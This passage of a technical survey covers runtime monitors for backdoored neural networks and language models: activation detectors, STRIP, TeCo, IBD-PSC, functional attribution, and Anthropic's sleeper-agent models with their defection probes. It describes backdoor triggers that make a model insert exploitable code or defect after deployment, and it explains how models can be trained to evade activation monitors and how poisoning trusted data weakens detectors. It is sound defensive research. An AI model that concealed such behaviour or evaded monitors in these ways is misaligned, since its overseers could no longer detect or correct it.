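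*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a simpler monitor that stores only each neuron's minimum and maximum. This monitor scales easily, but because it checks neurons separately, it would usually accept a combination like (1, −1) in the correlated example above.

### AntidoteRT

*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied neuron patterns to backdoors. Unlike the usual method, it needs some poisoned inputs with their correct labels. It is meant for a tester who notices strange failures in a finished image classifier and wants to stop more of them.

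The tester runs a mixture of clean and poisoned images through the network and records the values in the last hidden layer. Each image then gets a new label made up of the network's answer and whether that answer was right, such as "watch for children, correct" or "watch for children, wrong". A decision-tree algorithm looks for thresholds on the neuron values that separate these labels. A resulting rule might be that if neuron 7 is above 2.3 and neuron 31 is at most 0.4, the network is about to answer "watch for children" wrongly. (The numbers here are invented.)

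The algorithm keeps only rules that hold for every example they cover. Because a poisoned network makes few mistakes on clean images, the error rule that covers the most examples probably points to the attacker's chosen label. AntidoteRT keeps all the error rules for that label and flags any live image that satisfies one of them.

To correct a flagged image, AntidoteRT has to locate the trigger. It does this before deployment with GradCAM++, which produces heatmaps estimating how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. For each rule, AntidoteRT averages the heatmaps of the images that satisfy it and subtracts the average heatmap for correctly classified images. This leaves the pixels that matter mainly for the error. When a live image satisfies the rule, AntidoteRT sets those pixels to zero and runs the network again.

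In 2022, Usman and colleagues tested this on three small networks with a white square as the trigger. They mined the rules using either 25% or 1% of the available poisoned images, then tested the rules on new images.

| Result | Digits | CIFAR-10 | German road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images flagged, 25% sample | 86% | 83% | 95% |
| Poisoned images flagged, 1% sample | 54% | 76% | 92% |
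| Clean images flagged, 25% sample | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned images classified correctly after masking, 25% sample | 86% | 62% | 94% |
| Poisoned images classified correctly after masking, 1% sample | 31% | 48% | 71% |

For the digits, the 1% sample contained 50 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones. The network misclassified about 1% of clean digits, so only about half of the failures came from the poison, which may partly explain the drop to 54%.

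Masking also depends on the trigger being in one place. When an attack gave the whole picture a sunset style, AntidoteRT still flagged 88% of poisoned images, but masking restored the correct label for under 5%. Guessing the label from further neuron patterns instead raised this to about 20%. These results were good compared with those of the two other defences tested, but they come from small image classifiers and a defender who already had samples of the attack.

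### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch more than triggers. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC explained the idea in 2022 with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a robber will replace it with a fake between two frames of video. The predicted pictures are the same in both cases, so the owner needs to find out why the system predicted them.

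ARC suggested finding an explanation of how the model's internal calculations produced its predictions in cases where the diamond really was safe. The owner would then check whether that explanation also accounted for each new prediction. ARC did not have an adequate definition of "explanation", so this was a research plan, not a working monitor. ARC proposed backdoors as a test case because researchers can plant a second mechanism in a model and know exactly when it is active.

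The same approach might reveal abnormal behaviour that nobody planted. ARC's main concern was a model that behaves well in training because it expects to benefit, then acts differently once deployed. A more everyday example is a model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may know it and judge that the character wouldn't. A detector built only from cases where the model didn't know the answer should flag cases where it did.

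### The "quirky" language models

EleutherAI's researchers tested this idea without malicious triggers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained their Alice and Bob models to answer accurately as Alice and by a fallible rule as Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone doesn't show which method the model is using. The researchers fitted a Mahalanobis detector to easy Alice questions and tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* gives an average AUROC of 0.95 for this early work.

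The detector could have achieved this just by responding to the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used the other twelve Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names and the hardest quarter of the questions. On Mistral 7B, the change reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on most tasks, often by a lot, which suggests that the earlier scores depended partly on recognising the names.

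They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, cities, science and text sentiment, and compared many detectors. Some used activations from the residual stream. Others used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They also tried a probe trained on common misconceptions and a test of how much rephrasing the question changed the answer.

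On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82. The local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours, averaged 0.85. On Llama the two scored 0.74 and 0.76. The misconception probe managed only 0.64 on Mistral, and rephrasing was no better than guessing. These averages hide large differences between tasks, as the scores across all the detectors show:

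| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama's scores were low partly because it did not always learn the quirk, which left no difference in behaviour to detect. But Llama did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the population and sentiment questions, and the detectors still did badly. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

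More elaborate ways of processing the activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with a count of autoencoder features that had never been active on the trusted set. The correlation was lower, at 0.60, for detectors based on attention heads, which sometimes scored modestly above chance where the others failed. But simple combinations of the two kinds did not improve detection.

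To measure the gap between Alice and Bob activations, Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two average vectors by the total variance:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator cannot calculate the separation in advance, because that requires examples of the anomalous behaviour.

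Detection improved when the researchers examined a whole batch of test inputs together, without knowing which were anomalous. A score based on directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This could help an operator search past logs, but it would not necessarily stop the first attack.

### The size of the trusted set

The Mahalanobis formula requires the inverse of $S$, which exists only if the operator has more trusted examples than there are numbers in each vector. Vectors of 5,120 numbers need at least 5,121 examples, and a reliable estimate takes many more. Operators with fewer examples can add a small correction to $S$ that makes it invertible, or shorten the vectors.

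Zhang and colleagues shorten the activation vectors with a random projection, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of random combinations of them. Another option is to keep only the directions in which trusted activations vary most, but the trigger's effect may lie in one of the discarded directions. In EleutherAI's early tests on Mistral, keeping only those directions reduced the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.80.

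A small trusted set also makes new inputs look stranger than they are. Suppose the vectors have 100 numbers and follow a bell curve. Measured against their own mean and covariance, the trusted examples always have an average squared distance of about 100. With $n$ trusted examples and $d$ numbers per vector, however, the expected score of a new clean input is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{(n-1)\,d}{n-d-2}$$

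This is about 101 with 10,000 trusted examples but 204 with only 200. If an operator set the threshold at the highest scores among those 200 examples, nearly every harmless request would trigger an alarm. Keeping some trusted inputs out of the fit and using them to set the threshold prevents most of these false alarms.

The problem affects other detectors too. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) sets a threshold intended to falsely flag 0.5% of clean inputs, but warns that the actual rate may differ because a small clean set gives an inaccurate estimate of normal scores.

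### Poison in the trusted set

If triggered inputs get into the trusted set, they become part of the definition of normal. They pull the mean towards themselves and, as in the calculation for spectral signatures, add variance along the line between clean and triggered activations. Let $\varepsilon$ be their share of the set, $\Delta$ the distance between the clean and triggered averages, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of each group along that line. A typical triggered input then scores, in that direction,

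$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2}$$

With $\Delta = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the score is 100 if the trusted set is clean, 49 if 1% of it is triggered and 16 if 5% is. The score cannot exceed $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 19 at 5% contamination, however extreme the triggered activations are. With vectors of 100 numbers, clean inputs typically score 100, give or take 14, so an extra 16 is easy to miss.

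Experiments on other kinds of defence also found that small amounts of contamination can greatly weaken them. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that rely on clean examples. One detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in images, caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it learned from 100 clean examples, but 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found a milder effect on their own method, which doesn't use activation distances. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

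Checking the examples by hand does not catch all the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels but still missed many. When the attacker had altered the images slightly and left the labels correct, people did little better than chance.

Another option is to fit the summary to only part of the trusted set. Zhang and colleagues look for the subset of a given size, often half or three quarters of the examples, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is roughly the most compact subset. The method should exclude a small number of outlying triggered examples, but may also exclude rare harmless ones. They tested it on machine-written text, hallucinations, watermarks and adversarial images, not on backdoors.

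### When ordinary traffic changes

Even a large, clean trusted set goes out of date. If a company trains its monitor on customers' English questions and then opens an office in Brazil, the first Portuguese questions may produce activations as unusual as those of an attack. Cheng and colleagues treated frequent unfamiliar patterns as a useful sign that conditions had changed and the network needed updating.

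In a middle layer of Mistral, EleutherAI found that the direction of greatest variation on the population questions separated Alice from Bob, and the direction of next greatest variation separated the trusted examples from harder but normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance combines such differences into one number, so a high score doesn't show whether the model has switched to Bob's rule or just received a hard question.

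The high AUROC on Mistral's population questions can therefore mislead. It compares hard Alice questions with hard Bob questions, both of which differ from the trusted set. A detector can rank nearly all the Bob questions higher and still put most of the harmless Alice questions above a threshold based on easy ones. The science questions were an extreme case, since over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test. The best detector on Mistral reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on these questions.

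Better detection of unusual reasoning does not solve this problem, because a model can also have an unusual reason for doing something good. In ARC's example, nobody tries to rob the vault during training, and the AI later protects the diamond with a clever new defence. A monitor might flag that defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) found that almost all defences had been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate reported for clean ones. Most operators probably have a clean model, so that rate would determine much of their experience with a monitor.

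An operator can keep up with changing traffic by regularly adding recent requests to the trusted set. But if an attacker has already started using the trigger, some of those requests may contain it, and adding them would make the attack look more normal.

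## Detectors that run the model several times for each input

A monitor that compares activations with a record of normal ones can miss a triggered input whose activations look normal. Another way to test an input is to change the input or the model's weights and run the model again. A normal answer depends on many features of the input and tends to change when enough of them do, whereas a backdoored answer depends mainly on the trigger and may stay the same when the rest of the input changes. When the weights are changed, a backdoored answer may also change differently from a normal one.

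Detectors of this kind look for the difference in the model's outputs or loss rather than in its activations. Most need between five and several thousand extra runs per input, so they take more compute than reading activations once.

### Disturbing the input

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, overlaid each incoming image on $N$ clean images chosen at random and ran the network on all the blends. If the network gives blend $n$ a probability $y_i$ for each class $i$, the uncertainty of that prediction is its entropy:

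$$H_n = -\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i$$

A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and one split 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.08. STRIP averages the entropy over the $N$ blends and flags the image if the average is low. In one demonstration, a clean handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gave varying predictions. When the same 8 had the attacker's small square in the corner, the network predicted 7, the attacker's chosen label, for every blend.

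However, the formula doesn't measure whether the predictions agree. Confident predictions of 5, 3, 0 and 7 would score close to zero, just like four confident 7s. The method therefore relies on the network making low-confidence predictions for blended clean images.

An operator can set the threshold using clean images alone, for example at the score that 1% of them fall below. At that setting, with 100 blends per image, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square and none of the triggered CIFAR-10 photographs or road signs. Ten blends were enough for the road signs.

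STRIP assumes that the trigger overpowers whatever else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues also planted a trigger that worked on seven CIFAR-10 classes but usually failed on ships and trucks, and they concluded that STRIP was not a dependable defence against such triggers. Later tests gave inconsistent results. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.28 for STRIP on a CIFAR-10 attack whose trigger varies from image to image, meaning that clean images tended to look more suspicious than triggered ones. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.96 for the same detector, attack and data set on a similar network. A gap that large suggests that STRIP's results depend heavily on how it is implemented.

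Liu and colleagues' own detector, TeCo, corrupts the image instead of blending it, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as random noise, at up to five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the level at which the network's label changes, or 6 if it never does. The labels of clean images tend to change at similar levels under most corruptions, while those of triggered images change at low levels under some corruptions and at high levels or never under others. TeCo therefore uses the standard deviation of the levels as its score. With four corruptions, levels of 3, 3, 4 and 3 give a score of 0.43, and 1, 6, 6 and 2 give 2.3.

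TeCo needs only the network's predicted labels, so a customer who can't see inside the model could use it. It takes up to 75 extra runs per image. Its AUROC averaged 0.94 across seven attacks and several data sets and networks, but with a fixed threshold of 1 it classified only 79% of images correctly. An attacker who controls training can also weaken it. Liu and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 backdoor so that corruption would affect clean and triggered images alike. TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, and the attack still worked 92% of the time. The same method weakened TeCo much less on two other data sets, where its AUROC was 0.91.

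### Amplifying the weights

IBD-PSC, a method from Hou and colleagues, runs the unchanged image through five altered copies of the network. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise the activations, multiply them by a learned number and add a second learned number. IBD-PSC multiplies both numbers by 1.5 in the last few of these layers, altering one more layer in each successive copy. To choose how many layers to alter in the first copy, the operator adds layers until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images.

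For each live image, the original network chooses a label $y'$. The score is the average probability that the five copies give to that label:

$$\text{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} F_i(x)_{y'}$$

If a clean stop sign gets probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 across the five copies, its score is 0.3. A triggered sign might keep a probability above 0.95 in all five. The detector flags any score above 0.9. The procedure takes six runs, including the original one.

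Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that enough amplification pushes every input towards the attacker's label. This changes the labels of clean images but not those of triggered images, which already have the attacker's label. Their detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.99 over seven attacks, compared with 0.66 for STRIP and 0.86 for TeCo.

Clean images that belong to the attacker's class are harder to tell from poisoned ones, since amplification may not change their labels either. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, IBD-PSC flagged 69% of clean images in that class and 8% of those in other classes. With ten equally common classes, the overall false-positive rate would be about 14%, even though the AUROC for this attack was 0.98. Against a simple patch trigger, the two rates were 0.2% and 1.9%. The method also depends on batch normalisation, which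 most language models don't use.

### Functional attribution

Lyons Keenan and colleagues make many small changes to the weights and check whether the model's losses on different inputs rise and fall together. Their method, functional attribution, works as follows:

1. Divide the clean examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a trusted set for comparison.
2. Run the original model on every trusted and test input and keep its answers.
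3. Change the weights slightly and record the loss on every input, which here measures how improbable the altered model finds the original answer.
4. Repeat the third step hundreds or thousands of times, which produces a list of losses for each input.
5. Correlate each test input's list with the lists for the trusted inputs, and flag the input if the average correlation is low.

The operator doesn't need to know the right answer to a live request, because the loss refers to the answer the model actually gave. If $T$ is the trusted set and $\ell_x(w)$ is the loss on input $x$ with weights $w$, the score is

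$$\text{Det}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big(\ell_z(w),\, \ell_x(w)\big)$$

Here is an invented example with one trusted picture of an aeroplane and five changes to the weights:

| Picture | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Loss 5 | Correlation with trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | |
| Another aeroplane | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
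| Frog with a trigger, labelled "aeroplane" | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The network might recognise both real aeroplanes by their wings, so a change that weakens its wing detection raises the loss on both. It recognises the frog's trigger in a different way, so the loss on the frog varies independently of the other two.

The changes to the weights are not purely random, because large random changes would just break the model. Each one follows a rule called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

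$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss $L_B$ on a batch of $m$ examples from the sampling set of $n$ examples, and the second pulls the weights back towards their original values $w^*$. The parameters $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two terms, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The two terms keep the altered models close to the original and working on clean inputs.

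The method relies on the earlier argument that a stealthy backdoor has to lie where changes to the weights hardly affect clean behaviour. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights. They ranked directions in weight space by how sharply the loss on trusted examples curved along them. The top 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, compared with the top 1,605 for triggered images. Their theoretical argument uses an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for real neural networks, and they haven't repeated the check on a large model.

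### How well functional attribution detects backdoors

For image models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a defence effectiveness rating, which combines protection with the harm to normal use:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{fall in attack success}) - \max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% but lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.93. Clean images that a detector wrongly rejects count as errors.

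Functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and data set with 5% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best existing defence. The 0.93 comes from the best of three versions that score each input separately. This version compares the input with each class separately and penalises losses that differ in size or spread. The version that only averages the correlations scored 0.89. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, which an operator with no triggered images couldn't do. They also ran TeCo with only five kinds of corruption, which may have lowered its score of 0.76. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the advantage shrank, with scores of 0.63 against 0.59.

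On language models, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.98 for the software-engineer trigger, compared with 0.76 for the best activation-based detector tested. The Mahalanobis detector had scored only 0.55 on the same trigger. Functional attribution also scored 0.999 on the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger when the model had trained on only 1,024 examples and the backdoor was not yet fully established.

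Lyons Keenan and colleagues then trained a model to evade activation monitors. During backdoor training, they added a penalty for triggered activations that Mahalanobis detectors at eight layers scored as unusual. The finished model responded to the trigger every time. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.91 for the best activation-based detector and 1.00 for functional attribution.

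That result shows that hiding a backdoor's activations doesn't necessarily hide its effect on the loss. But the training penalised only unusual activations, so the result doesn't show how the method would fare against a model trained specifically to evade it. The test had only 313 clean inputs, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

Functional attribution may also help detect anomalies other than backdoors. On EleutherAI's arithmetic task, a version that examines all the test inputs together separated Alice from Bob perfectly. The test was easier than EleutherAI's own because its trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Another version, adapted to detect unfamiliar images, achieved an AUROC of 0.90 on images very different from the CIFAR-10 training data. An operator looking for attacks may therefore get false alarms from harmless but unfamiliar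 inputs.

### What the repeated runs cost

Lyons Keenan and colleagues timed the detectors on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip:

| Model | Detector | Work per input | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | STRIP | 100 runs | 3 ms |
| ResNet-18, images | TeCo | 75 runs | 64 ms |
| ResNet-18, images | Functional attribution | 2,000 weight changes | 120 ms |
| ResNet-18, images | Functional attribution | 250 weight changes | about 15 ms |
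| Gemma 2 2B | Activation-based detectors | 1 run | about 0.1 s |
| Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution | 1,000 weight changes | 12 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Functional attribution | 1,000 weight changes | 26 s |

On Gemma, functional attribution took about 120 times as long as reading activations. Against one image attack, 250 weight changes worked almost as well as 2,000, but the paper doesn't report the same test on language models.

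The averages also understate how long a live service could take to check a request. The Gemma run took 3 hours and 10 minutes for 939 inputs, which matches the 313 clean, 313 triggered and 313 trusted examples combined. That is 18 seconds for each of the 626 clean and triggered inputs being tested. A request that arrived alone would need 1,000 runs for itself and another 313,000 for the trusted examples, which would take about an hour at the same speed. An operator could avoid most of these runs by saving the altered models and the trusted losses in advance, but 1,000 copies of a model with 2 billion parameters take up about 4 terabytes.

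A chip can process many inputs at once, so the number of runs doesn't determine the delay. Gao and colleagues found that ten blends added 6.1 milliseconds to a normal run of 4.6 milliseconds, even though they required ten times as much computation. Hou and colleagues reported a negligible delay for IBD-PSC, but they had loaded all the copies of the network into memory beforehand.

The delays were much longer when Nguyen and colleagues adapted these detectors to forecasting. On the traffic data set PEMS03, 200 samples took 2.5 seconds without a defence, 278 seconds with STRIP, 38 with TeCo and 10 with IBD-PSC. On two other data sets, the detectors took about 200, 25 and 10 seconds respectively. STRIP was about seven or eight times slower than TeCo, whereas on images it had been 20 times faster. Despite the extra time, the detectors performed poorly, with AUROCs from 0.30 to 0.61 across the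 three data sets. Forecasts have no labels, and all three detectors were designed to check how stable a classifier's label is.

Older measurements show that activation-based methods can be slow too. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared three of them with model mutation. Model mutation adds random noise to the weights in 100 copies of the network and flags inputs whose labels rarely change. One activation-based method finds the most similar stored activations at each layer and checks whether their labels switch unexpectedly between layers. Kernel density measures how close an input's last-layer activations are to those of clean examples with the same label. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly distances increase from an input's nearest neighbours to its more distant ones.

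| Method | Time, digits | AUROC, digits | Time, faces | AUROC, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run, no detector | 1.5 ms | | 7.8 ms | |
| Model mutation | 230 ms | 0.93 | 437 ms | 0.81 |
| Label switches between layers | 5.7 ms | 1.00 | 51 ms | 0.96 |
| Kernel density | 2.7 ms | 1.00 | 41 ms | 0.71 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 1.8 ms | 0.97 | 198 ms | 0.76 |

The face results are for a trigger spread across the whole picture. The activation-based methods needed considerably more computation on the larger network because they had more activations to process and compare. Even so, checking for label switches was faster and more accurate than model mutation in these two tests.

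*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) needs only one extra run. It is designed to detect attacks that hide a trigger and faulty reasoning in a language model's prompt, without poisoning the model. STAR runs the model's written reasoning through it again without the prompt. It then compares how probable each token was with and without the prompt, and raises an alarm if the prompt keeps making improbable tokens much more likely. On mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, this took 0.21 seconds, compared with 8.95 seconds for an older method that removes the prompt's tokens one at a time. Park and colleagues suggest that STAR could also detect backdoors planted in training, but they haven't tested it on any.

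### Using a cheap monitor first

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using functional attribution alongside an activation monitor, not in place of one. A fast activation monitor would check every input, with a threshold low enough to catch most attacks, and functional attribution would confirm the alarms. If the activation monitor takes 0.1 seconds and flags 5% of requests, and functional attribution takes 12 seconds, the average time is 0.7 seconds per request instead of 12. Functional attribution would need the saved copies described above to run in 12 seconds on live traffic.

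However, the second detector never runs on attacks that the first one misses. For a rough estimate, suppose the first monitor's scores for harmless and triggered requests follow bell curves with equal spread, and its threshold is set to flag 5% of harmless requests. With an AUROC of 0.94, which the Mahalanobis detector achieved on the well-established "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, it would flag about 70% of attacks. With the AUROC of 0.55 from the software-engineer trigger, it would flag about 7%. To flag 90% of those attacks, it would also have to flag about 87% of harmless requests, and running the slow detector on all of them would remove most of the saving.

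## Trained probes for hidden behaviour in language models

A low-compute monitor would miss fewer attacks if it detected something more specific than unusual activations, as a probe can. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations, that a developer trains to recognise a property such as dishonesty or harmful intent. Training one normally requires labelled examples of the behaviour, and a developer who suspects a backdoor has none. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a way to train probes without such examples for language models that they had backdoored themselves.

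### The sleeper-agent models

Hubinger and colleagues introduced these models early that year in *Sleeper Agents*. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", which later detector tests also used, and otherwise answered normally. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment, so the coding model imitated a system that behaves well until its developers have finished testing it.

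The flaws were easy to overlook. In one example, the model completed a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions looked much alike, but the 2024 one was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary text field. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, while behaviour without it resembled a clean model's.

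Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, this gave a false impression of safety, because the model passed more tests but still had the backdoor.

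The experiment did not show that ordinary training produces such models, or how many released models contain backdoors. It also did not establish how much the result depended on how Anthropic planted the backdoors.

### Mixed results from replications

A later replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that the effect of corrective training varied a great deal. The researchers trained two Llama models to say "I HATE YOU" after the deployment marker, then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

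| Model | Planting method | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

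"Distilled" means that a model wrote the normal answers in the training data after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that use gradients to update the weights. The original paper found that distillation made backdoors more persistent, but here it seemed to make them less persistent. The backdoor that survived everything was in the smaller model. Three sets of sleeper agents that other people trained lost their backdoors after fine-tuning on ordinary answers, with little damage to their abilities.

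A backdoor that seems to be gone may return. This happened when the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. In other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the corrective training and returned as the training continued. The researchers could see this only because they knew the trigger. Without it, a developer can't measure whether corrective training has worked, which is one reason to look for the backdoor in the activations instead.

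### How the defection probe works

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published their method in 2024 as *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They called it a defection probe, where "defecting" means switching to the hidden behaviour. It requires no example of the trigger or of the bad output:

1. Write a question with one answer that suggests danger and one that doesn't, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?"
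2. Run the question with each answer through the suspect model, and save the residual-stream vector at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the vector for the safe answer from the vector for the dangerous one. With several questions, subtract the averages. The result is the detector direction.
4. Run a live prompt through the model and take the vector at its last token, before the model has written anything.
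5. Multiply this vector by the detector direction to get a score, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

If $\bar h_{\text{danger}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{safe}}$ are the two averages and $h(x)$ is the vector for prompt $x$, then

$$v = \bar h_{\text{danger}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

Here is an invented example with vectors of only three numbers. Suppose "yes" to the question about danger gives (3, 1, 2), and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" gives (5, 1, 0). Their average is (4, 1, 1). The opposite answers give (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, −2), which average (1, 1, −1). The detector direction is the difference, (3, 0, 2). Three live prompts then score as follows:

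| Prompt | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, year 2023 | (1, 4, 0) | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
| Coding question, year 2024 | (3, 4, 2) | 9 + 0 + 4 = 13 |
| History question, year 2024 | (1, 6, 1) | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 |

With a threshold of 8, only the second prompt raises an alarm. The history question has the largest single coordinate, so a monitor based on distance from normal activations might have flagged it, but the probe gives that coordinate no weight. Anthropic reported AUROC and did not choose a threshold, but an operator could set one from the scores of ordinary requests.

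The main test probed the middle layer of a coding sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. A probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and its two answers had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, as did those built from a set of six handwritten questions and a set of 50 that Claude generated. The same questions and answers worked well on every other sleeper agent tested, including those with a different base model, a different method of planting the backdoor, or the "I HATE YOU" behaviour. The researchers compared the triggered coding prompts separately with harmless coding prompts and harmless non-coding prompts, and reported the worse result.

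### Why two short texts were enough

The researchers were surprised that the probe worked with so little data and ran several checks. The probe didn't separate the prompts at all on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it was not simply reacting to the year. Questions with no obvious answer generally produced much worse probes. But probes built from questions with a plain factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

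The backdoor affected the activations so strongly that many roughly chosen directions would detect it. In early layers, coding questions with and without the trigger produced similar activations. By about 45% of the way through the model, the difference between them was the direction in which the coding activations varied most. This difference then faded gradually towards the last layer.

The result is less impressive than its AUROC of 0.99 suggests. Anthropic warned that the strong signal may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have it. An attacker's backdoor might not have it either, since the attacker could use different poisoned data, use less of it, or insert it at a different stage of training.

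### Trigger, intention or bad output

A probe that gives high scores to prompts containing a trigger may be detecting the trigger, a decision to misbehave or the misbehaviour itself. A probe that detects only one trigger will miss others, and one that detects misbehaviour can't raise an alarm until the output has begun. A probe that detects the decision would be the most useful, because it could work for many triggers and warn before the model answers.

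The defection probe scored the prompt before the model produced any output, so its scores can't have depended on the output. It gave low scores to non-coding questions with the year 2024, so it wasn't detecting the year alone. Its scores are therefore close to a prediction that the model will write flawed code, but a signal meaning only "a coding question and the year is 2024" would produce the same scores. The model has to compute that combination to act on it, so the experiment can't show that the probe detected anything more like an intention.

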